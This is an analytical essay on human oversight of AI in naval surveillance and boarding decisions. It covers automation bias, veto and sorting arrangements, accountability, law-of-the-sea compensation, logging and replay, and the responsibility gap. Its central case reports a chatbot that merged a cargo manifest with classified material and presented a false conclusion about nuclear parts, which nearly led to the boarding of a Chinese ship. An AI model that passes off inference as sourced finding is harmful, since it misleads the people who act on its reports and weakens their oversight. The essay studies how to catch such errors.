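Services can divide the work between people and software in several ways. Johnson, Green and colleagues, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, split the use of a weapon into 28 functions, from first detection to assessing the result. They expect the riskier functions to need a person more often. Besides being present, the person needs time to reach their own view, information that the software hasn't already filtered, and the authority to act on a disagreement.

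Usually the machine proposes an answer and a person confirms it. In the earlier example of dark ships, a watch had to match 50 contacts an hour at three minutes each. If software proposes the matches and gets 95% right, two or three an hour will be wrong. Checking each match properly takes as much work as before, but someone who approves each in ten seconds will catch only the obvious mistakes.

Another arrangement is for the machine to sort and the person to investigate. Suppose the software gives 40 of the matches a 99% probability and the other ten 79%, and these figures are calibrated. The 40 will contain 0.4 mistakes an hour on average and the ten will contain 2.1:

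| Arrangement | Minutes of work per hour | Wrong matches that get a proper check |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 50 for three minutes each | 150 | 2.5 of 2.5 |
| Approve all 50 in ten seconds each | 8 | None |
| Investigate the ten least certain | 30 | 2.1 of 2.5 |

Sorting saves most of the work and catches most of the mistakes, but only if the scores are good. If the mistakes are spread evenly across the 50 matches, the ten least certain will contain an average of only 0.5 mistakes, and nobody will check the other 40 matches. The watch should therefore check a few high-scoring matches at random too. Sorting is the best arrangement for most maritime surveillance, where the analyst has minutes or hours and can ask for another photograph. Systems like Nordic Warden already work this way, although their users may come to treat unflagged ships as harmless.

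The third arrangement is for the machine to act unless somebody stops it. This suits actions that the watch can reverse, such as merging duplicate tracks, as long as the software keeps the originals. It may also be the only way to stop a missile that is seconds away. But a veto is little use if the person can't form a view in time. Only 38 seconds passed between Rogers turning the firing key and the missiles hitting the airliner. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which faulty identification by Patriot air-defence systems contributed to three deaths, partly because the units' practice was to default to the automated settings.

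Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, used a human version of the same arrangement. Under "command by negation", his subordinates carried on unless he objected, which made him more dependent on what they told him. Replacing them with software would speed up the reports but would not give him more time to question them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control a system. If a watchstander has to justify every override in writing but can accept an answer with one click, he will learn to accept the machine's answers. A service can remove that incentive by requiring a short reason for both, at least for boardings and attacks. It should also let junior staff pause an engagement, because a lawyer or the captain of a smaller ship may be the first to notice a mistake. A pause during a real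 missile attack could lead to the loss of the ship, so the service would have to set how long a pause lasts and who can end it.

### What naval officers ask for

In 1988, Crowe proposed that the large screens on Aegis ships show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separate crucial data from the rest. He also wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm or correct important reports, especially any that changed the picture just as the captain was about to fire. On Vincennes, that officer would have needed only a glance at his console. The rule would be just as useful with fusion software. When the probability of an identification suddenly jumps from 40% to 95%, the report that caused the jump is worth checking.

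Babick's *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, published in July 2026, gives a more recent list. An XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second-in-command. Babick wants tools that are bounded, transparent and resilient. They should run on the ship's own hardware, because satellite links fail, enemies jam them, and transmitting can reveal the ship's position. They should also show the reason for each flag, the confidence level, and the records used.

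His examples are mostly maintenance, paperwork and emergency procedures, where a sailor can usually check the advice against a manual or a machine. Identifying a contact is harder to check, so showing the source of each conclusion matters even more. A display of "tanker, 87%" would be more useful if one more click showed that the satellite's length measurement had raised the figure from 13%.

Babick wants sailors to trust the software enough to use it, but not so much that they stop thinking. He also asks whether losing it in a serious fight would be a liability the crew hasn't trained for. Drills without the software would answer that. Turning it off on a live watch would make the picture worse for an hour, so a few analysts could instead match contacts by hand from recorded traffic while the normal watch continues.

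The ship should keep a record of analysts' unaided scores. If one analyst's score falls from 80 right out of 100 to 70, that could be chance, but the same fall in the combined scores of a team of ten almost certainly would not be. Analysts who record their own answers before seeing the software's, as in the log described earlier, would get some unaided practice every day.

Another drill could test how crews handle a partial equipment failure like the one on Gettysburg, which is harder to notice than a blank screen. In a simulator, instructors could hide a third of the friendly replies without telling the crew, then change the watch halfway through. They would record how long somebody took to notice, whether the outgoing watch passed on the warning, and how quickly the captain stopped firing when a junior sailor told him to.

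## Who answers for the result

Premise 5 is that somebody still answers for the result. After a wrongful boarding, that can mean any of four things:

| Kind of accountability | The question | The usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | Who was in charge? | The commander loses the post or a promotion, even if somebody else made the mistake |
| Individual fault | Who acted carelessly, or worse? | Discipline, retraining or prosecution |
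| State liability | Which country caused the loss? | That country pays compensation |
| Duty to explain | What happened, and why? | The service gives an account to the victims, a court, the legislature or another government |

A service can meet one of these responsibilities and fail another. A government may compensate a shipowner for a boarding without ever explaining it, and a captain may lose his command because of an engineer's mistake.

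### The captain, the contractor and the state

US Navy Regulations call a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute", and a captain who delegates a task still answers for how it turns out. Software doesn't change that rule, but it reduces what the captain controls. He can retrain a careless lookout, but he can't change a contractor's code, an alert threshold that fleet headquarters chose, or a track that an ally sent. If the Navy removes him, the fault in the code will remain.

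In criminal law, "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning. A commander is guilty if he knew, or should have known, that his subordinates were committing war crimes and did nothing to prevent or punish them. A program can't commit a crime, so this doctrine doesn't cover its mistakes, and a prosecutor would have to prove the commander's own guilt.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a navy has held a captain responsible. Reports conflict about Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded USS Gettysburg when her crew shot down an American jet in December 2024. Marine Corps Times wrote that he "was relieved from his post" the following month, which sounds like a dismissal, though naval officers also "relieve" one another at every ordinary handover. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) records that Captain John Lucas relieved Hodges on 30 January 2025, nearly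 two years after Hodges took command, and gives no cause. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that Hodges had finished his tour, but calls a ceremony at sea uncommon.

The Navy is usually more direct when it dismisses somebody. Three weeks later it removed the captain of the carrier Harry S. Truman, which had collided with a merchant ship, over "a loss of confidence in his ability to command", according to Seapower's *Commanding Officer of USS Harry S. Truman Relieved* (2025). Hodges therefore probably left on schedule. The Navy may still have disciplined him, because U.S. Fleet Forces Command refers to "appropriate accountability actions" without naming any, and that part of the published investigation is redacted. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility in writing for failing "to effectively assess the total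 risk" that the carrier group was running.

Individual fault depends on what a person could reasonably have known and done. A watchstander who confirms a tanker's name when a clear photograph shows a different hull is careless, whether a colleague or a program proposed the name. With fusion software, people who never see the contact may also be at fault. One is the engineer who set the error in a ship's measured length at 20 metres when it was really 40, which was enough to change which ship the software named in the earlier tanker example. Another is the official who accepted the program without testing its calibration.

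American courts seldom hold the contractor liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from lawsuits over its design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had warned of dangers it knew about. Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, which USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, sued the United States and companies involved in building the Aegis system. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. Software that learns its rules from data might be harder to protect under *Boyle*, since nobody writes precise specifications for what it will learn. A court might therefore allow a shipowner's claim over a peacetime boarding, but this argument is untested.

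Automation changes state liability least, because international law treats a navy's acts as acts of its state. The victim's government doesn't need to find out who wrote the software. If three countries contributed to the surveillance picture and one of them boarded the ship, the country that boarded it is normally liable. An ally that passed on a bad track in good faith usually isn't liable.

The duty to explain an assessment changes most when fusion is automated. An investigator can question an analyst who wrote an assessment alone. But when a contractor's program combines reports from a coastguard, a navy and an ally, perhaps nobody knows why a probability rose, and the owners of the data and the program may each withhold their part as classified or as a trade secret.

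More sources also mean more places where a warning can get lost. In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems didn't exchange the necessary data. Somebody had apparently recorded the relevant fact, but it didn't reach the people choosing targets.

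People harmed by a mistake may want an explanation as much as a punishment. Accounts by the aircrew Gettysburg fired on reached social media before the Navy published anything. According to Marine Corps Times, investigators found that the aircrew were upset that nobody was fixing the problem and that "there seemed to be a lack of accountability".

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had stated that she was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN that September, relying on four people familiar with it. Other outlets relayed the details, most fully Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and Raw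 Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026):

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, which has its headquarters in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. A special operations analyst put this to a chatbot. It combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was parts for nuclear weapons.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
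4. Commanders planned an interception. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
5. Officials looked into the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

The chatbot's answer mixed the manifest with other material, so a reader could no longer separate what the manifest listed from what the software had inferred. The answer may have included references, but no public account mentions any. The formatting then hid the remaining clue to the claim's origin, which was that a chatbot had written the answer. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar layout apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

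The failure was that the analyst sent out a chatbot's inference as a finding and nobody between the analyst and the aircraft checked it against the manifest. Formatting a report with AI is harmless if the contents are sound, and a human typist could have laid out the same false claim.

People stopped the operation, but they found the error "only just before the planned operation", according to CNN's text as reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but that seems to be a misreading, because CNN describes officials examining the analyst's report. The public accounts don't explain why the officials examined it. A routine check before every boarding would probably catch the next false report too, but if they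 looked only because one officer had a hunch, the next one might get through.

CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, so the description of the report as "entirely false" rests on one unnamed source. Only two of the four sources described armed personnel preparing to board. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, although an official told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be an adapted commercial product, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. The command and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

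The error was a chatbot's conclusion, not a probability from tracking software. No public account mentions a confidence score, a prior or any alternative explanation of the cargo. The case is therefore poor evidence on whether probabilistic fusion works, although fused tracks can lose their sources in the same way when one headquarters passes them to another.

Calculating a probability would at least have required somebody to supply a prior. Nuclear weapons parts are so rarely shipped that, as with the smuggling alerts, most alarms would be false unless earlier intelligence had pointed to this ship.

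CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the school strike, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports. They also want to know whether there were other serious failures the military has not disclosed. The Pentagon's inspector general may be less able to investigate than before. House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to Hegseth, the defence secretary, about his overhaul of that office, which critics had called "a coordinated assault on oversight, accountability, and whistleblowers".

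### The rules in force

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for military AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. A 2022 pathway turned the principles into tasks. A 2023 strategy added four headings from GAO, Congress's auditor: data, governance, performance and monitoring.

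Schuler reports that the principles remain in effect in 2026, but the Pentagon has assigned few people to carry them out. By February the office in charge of responsible use had filled three of the ten posts authorised for that work, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that the Pentagon's main AI office had earlier been late in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the 2023 strategy.

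The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has two jobs that conflict. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, it leads the writing of AI policy and also works to remove barriers to adoption. The office now describes its mission as accelerating adoption and lists speed first in its approach. An official responsible for both jobs will probably find it easier to count new users than prevented mistakes.

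Hegseth pushed further towards speed in his AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, promising to "unleash experimentation, eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff at every level of classification. He also told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. These terms stop suppliers from setting stricter limits, so any such limits on military use must now come from the law or the Pentagon's own policy.

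The senators also complain that the administration has revoked National Security Memorandum 25. President Biden issued it in 2024 with a framework that banned some uses of AI in national security and required safeguards for others. Defenders of the new approach argue that the United States must not fall behind China. This is a reason to adopt the software quickly, but not to skip checking a manifest before launching aircraft, which takes minutes.

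Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, was last reissued in January 2023 and was still in force in early 2026. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships against missiles arriving too fast for people to handle. A chatbot that describes a cargo or a program that ranks ships for boarding is not a weapon, so it doesn't need that approval, even if armed people act on its output within the hour.

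NATO adopted its six AI principles in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They include lawfulness, explainability and traceability, and a requirement that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Each member applies them through its own procedures, and NATO has no penalty for a member that doesn't. The principles also don't specify which country's personnel are responsible when members work together. If a British system like Nordic Warden rates a tanker as high risk and an Estonian patrol boat stops it, an officer in either country could reasonably hold the other country responsible.

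International talks have produced no binding rule on any of this. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They work by consensus, so one state can block a text, and their expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed principles on military AI that affirm human responsibility, but the United States and China did not. Even a strong treaty from Geneva would probably not cover software that only recommends which ship to stop, because the talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets.

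### When the suspicion proves unfounded

The law of the sea is older than these principles, and it is more useful to a shipowner, because it provides for payment. Two articles of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set different tests:

| | Article 106 | Article 110(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Seizing a ship on suspicion of piracy | Boarding a foreign ship on one of the grounds that Article 110 allows |
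| Compensation is due if | The navy seized the ship "without adequate grounds" | The suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it |
| Does a reasonable mistake excuse the navy? | Yes | No |

Good software records would help a navy under Article 106 by letting it show what evidence it had. They would help much less under Article 110(3), which requires the navy to compensate a wrongly suspected ship for any loss, however good the software was, unless the ship's own conduct justified the suspicion. A navy that boards a hundred ships, each with a calibrated 80% chance of being stateless, should expect about 20 to be properly registered. If it owes those 20 an average of $50,000 each, the total is $1 million, which it could budget for in advance.

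The phrase about the ship's own conduct will matter more as software relies on AIS gaps. A navy might argue that a ship that stopped broadcasting brought the boarding on itself. That would be unfair to a crew near the Strait of Hormuz that had done so on official advice.

Neither article fits the Chinese ship well. Article 110 doesn't list carrying weapons parts as a ground for boarding a ship, so in peacetime the United States would normally have needed China's consent. A 2005 protocol on unlawful acts at sea also requires that consent. In a war, a navy may stop and search neutral merchant ships that it reasonably suspects of carrying contraband to the enemy. The 1909 London Declaration, which never formally came into force, would have denied compensation to the owner of a wrongly captured ship if the captor had "good reasons". A chatbot's unchecked answer would be hard to defend as a good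 reason. No public account gives the legal basis the commanders had in mind.

Careful human analysis has led to similar mistakes. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed her for weeks, leaving her stranded at sea, until Saudi inspectors, with American experts present, searched her cargo and found no such chemicals. The United States refused to apologise or pay, saying it had acted on credible intelligence.

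Private claims against the United States face further obstacles. In 2011 a US Navy frigate on a NATO mission fired on a Taiwanese fishing boat that pirates were using as a base, and killed its captain, whom the pirates were holding hostage. His widow sued, and in 2015 an American appeals court dismissed the case, reasoning in part that judges should not second-guess military decisions of that kind. Governments sometimes pay anyway. In 1996, nearly eight years after Flight 655 was shot down, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability.

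### Logs, labels and replay

A service that wants to explain a conclusion needs four kinds of record: what went into the software, which version was running, what people did with the answer, and which words a machine wrote. Most of this is ordinary engineering. The tanker example, in which ship B turned out to be the likeliest match, might leave a log like this one, with invented times:

| Time | Entry | Traces back to | Probability that B is the tanker |
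|---|---|---|---|
| 06:10 | Positions of ships A and B | Satellite image | 13% |
| 06:25 | Lengths of ships A and B | Same satellite image | 87% |
| 07:40 | Ally reports "probable tanker, 185 metres" | Same satellite image, through two headquarters | 87% |
| 07:55 | Watch officer changes the label to "confirmed", giving the reason "ally agrees" | No new evidence | 87% |

If B turns out to be another ship, an investigator can see from the log that the software gave a 13% chance that it wasn't the tanker, and that the watch officer dismissed this doubt because of an ally's report that repeated the same image. The officer made the mistake, but the display may be partly to blame if it didn't show where the ally's information came from. Without the log, the investigator would find only a track marked "confirmed".

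Replay means running the same version of the software on the same inputs after an incident. The investigator can then change one input at a time. If she removes the two lengths, B falls back to 13%, so the length measurement decided the match. The software must receive the reports in the order they arrived. A satellite image taken at 05:00 that reached headquarters at 09:00 couldn't have helped anybody at 08:00, so a replay that sorts reports by measurement time would make the watch look more careless than it was.

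Some programs can give different answers to the same input. A tracker that uses random samples will give the same result again if the log keeps the random seed. Language models are harder to replay because their answers can vary and a supplier may withdraw the model. A navy therefore needs the full question and answer on file, and a contract that lets it keep a working copy of the version it used. Services are still learning to buy this kind of product. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and urges them to collect lessons from earlier purchases.

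Storage is a weak reason for not keeping position data. At 200 bytes each, including a label for the source and time, the US Coast Guard's 120 million AIS messages a day come to 24 gigabytes, or about nine terabytes a year, which fits on one large disk. Radar recordings and images take far more space, so a service might keep them for a few months and then keep only those that led to a boarding or an attack.

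Labels on machine-written text are also easy to add, but a single "AI-assisted" stamp would be nearly useless. The same stamp would have been just as accurate on the Chinese ship report if the analyst had read the manifest herself and used AI only for the layout. A useful label would distinguish text that AI reworded from a conclusion that AI reached, and would be attached to the sentence concerned so that it stays there when the sentence is copied into a new document. The system that releases reports could also block any claim about a ship's cargo that has no link to the document behind it. An analyst in a hurry might link to the wrong page, but the officer planning the boarding would at least have a source to check.

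Keeping records also creates risks. A smuggler would learn from a stolen log which behaviour sets off an alert. Staff may write less candidly if they expect a lawyer to read every entry. Secret sources are a smaller obstacle to record-keeping, because the log can identify each source by a code number and a cleared investigator can look up the rest. An ally may still refuse to share even that.

An analyst's written assessment also leaves a record, and American intelligence agencies have fairly strict rules for it. Their analytic standards require writers to describe the reliability of their sources and to separate evidence from judgment. The standards also assign probability ranges to words, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. A reader can also ask the analyst which possibilities she considered and rejected, though by then she may remember her reasoning as neater than it was. The standards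 were written for the intelligence agencies' analytic products, and it is unclear from public accounts whether they applied to the report on the Chinese ship.

Software can keep a better record of its work than an analyst does, because it can save every intermediate step and repeat the calculation, but it does so only if the buyer asks for this. Handwritten records can also be flawed. The Washington Times reports that investigators found improperly recorded deck logs aboard the Truman after its collision.

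### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines open a "responsibility gap". People are responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen and controlled it. A learning machine gets its rules from data, not from its designers, and its operators can't follow its reasoning. When it does harm, nobody meets these conditions, and the machine can't sensibly be blamed either. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He concluded that using them would be wrong, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

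The argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to a watch floor. Suppose a well-tested program identifies a ship as a particular tanker with 97% probability, the watch officer accepts the identification, and the captain orders a boarding. It turns out to be the wrong ship, and a sailor aboard dies in the confusion. The engineers, the officer and the captain may all have done their jobs properly.

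But a careful analyst who is right 97% of the time is also wrong three times in a hundred, and people don't usually conclude that her work opens a gap in responsibility; some accidents are nobody's fault. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared the problem with other engineering, where society sets a tolerable failure rate for things like bridges and blames whoever builds or uses one that doesn't meet that standard. A captain can foresee that about three in a hundred identifications will be wrong, though not which ones, and he chooses to act anyway.

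This reply depends on somebody knowing the failure rate. A navy can measure that rate for positions and could measure it for identities, but not for intent. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest against software that judges a crew's intent and very weak against software that estimates a ship's position.

Another proposal is that a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the software does. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested this for military robots. Victims would know whom to hold responsible, and the officer might be more careful about approving the program. Critics can object that agreeing to take the blame doesn't make the officer guilty. Naval officers already accept a similar arrangement, however, since a captain answers for a collision that happens while he is asleep.

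A more practical gap arises when many people each have a small share in a decision. Suppose four people check each report, and each would catch 70% of false reports if working alone. Fewer than 1 false report in 100 would get past all four. If each of them relaxes a little, trusting the software and the other three, and catches only 40%, about 13 in 100 would get through. That is 16 times as many, yet a disciplinary board looking at any one of the four would find only a mild lapse.

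The wrong person can also be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the human nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure that he or she barely controlled. This could easily happen to the analyst in the Chinese ship case, who was at fault, since he or she could have opened the manifest and should have labelled the answer. But other people decided to give three million staff access to chatbots before agreeing how to check the answers, and analysts were reportedly under growing pressure to issue reports faster. If the Pentagon disciplines only the analyst, those conditions will remain.

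Most of the responsibility can be assigned before the software goes into use. One named officer could answer for its calibration, another for the thresholds that trigger alerts, and a third for checking the original source before any boarding. Each would need the power to stop its use if its performance figures became poor. If an officer refuses to sign for software that scores intent because nobody can show how often it is right, the service has a good reason to keep that score out of the decision to board.
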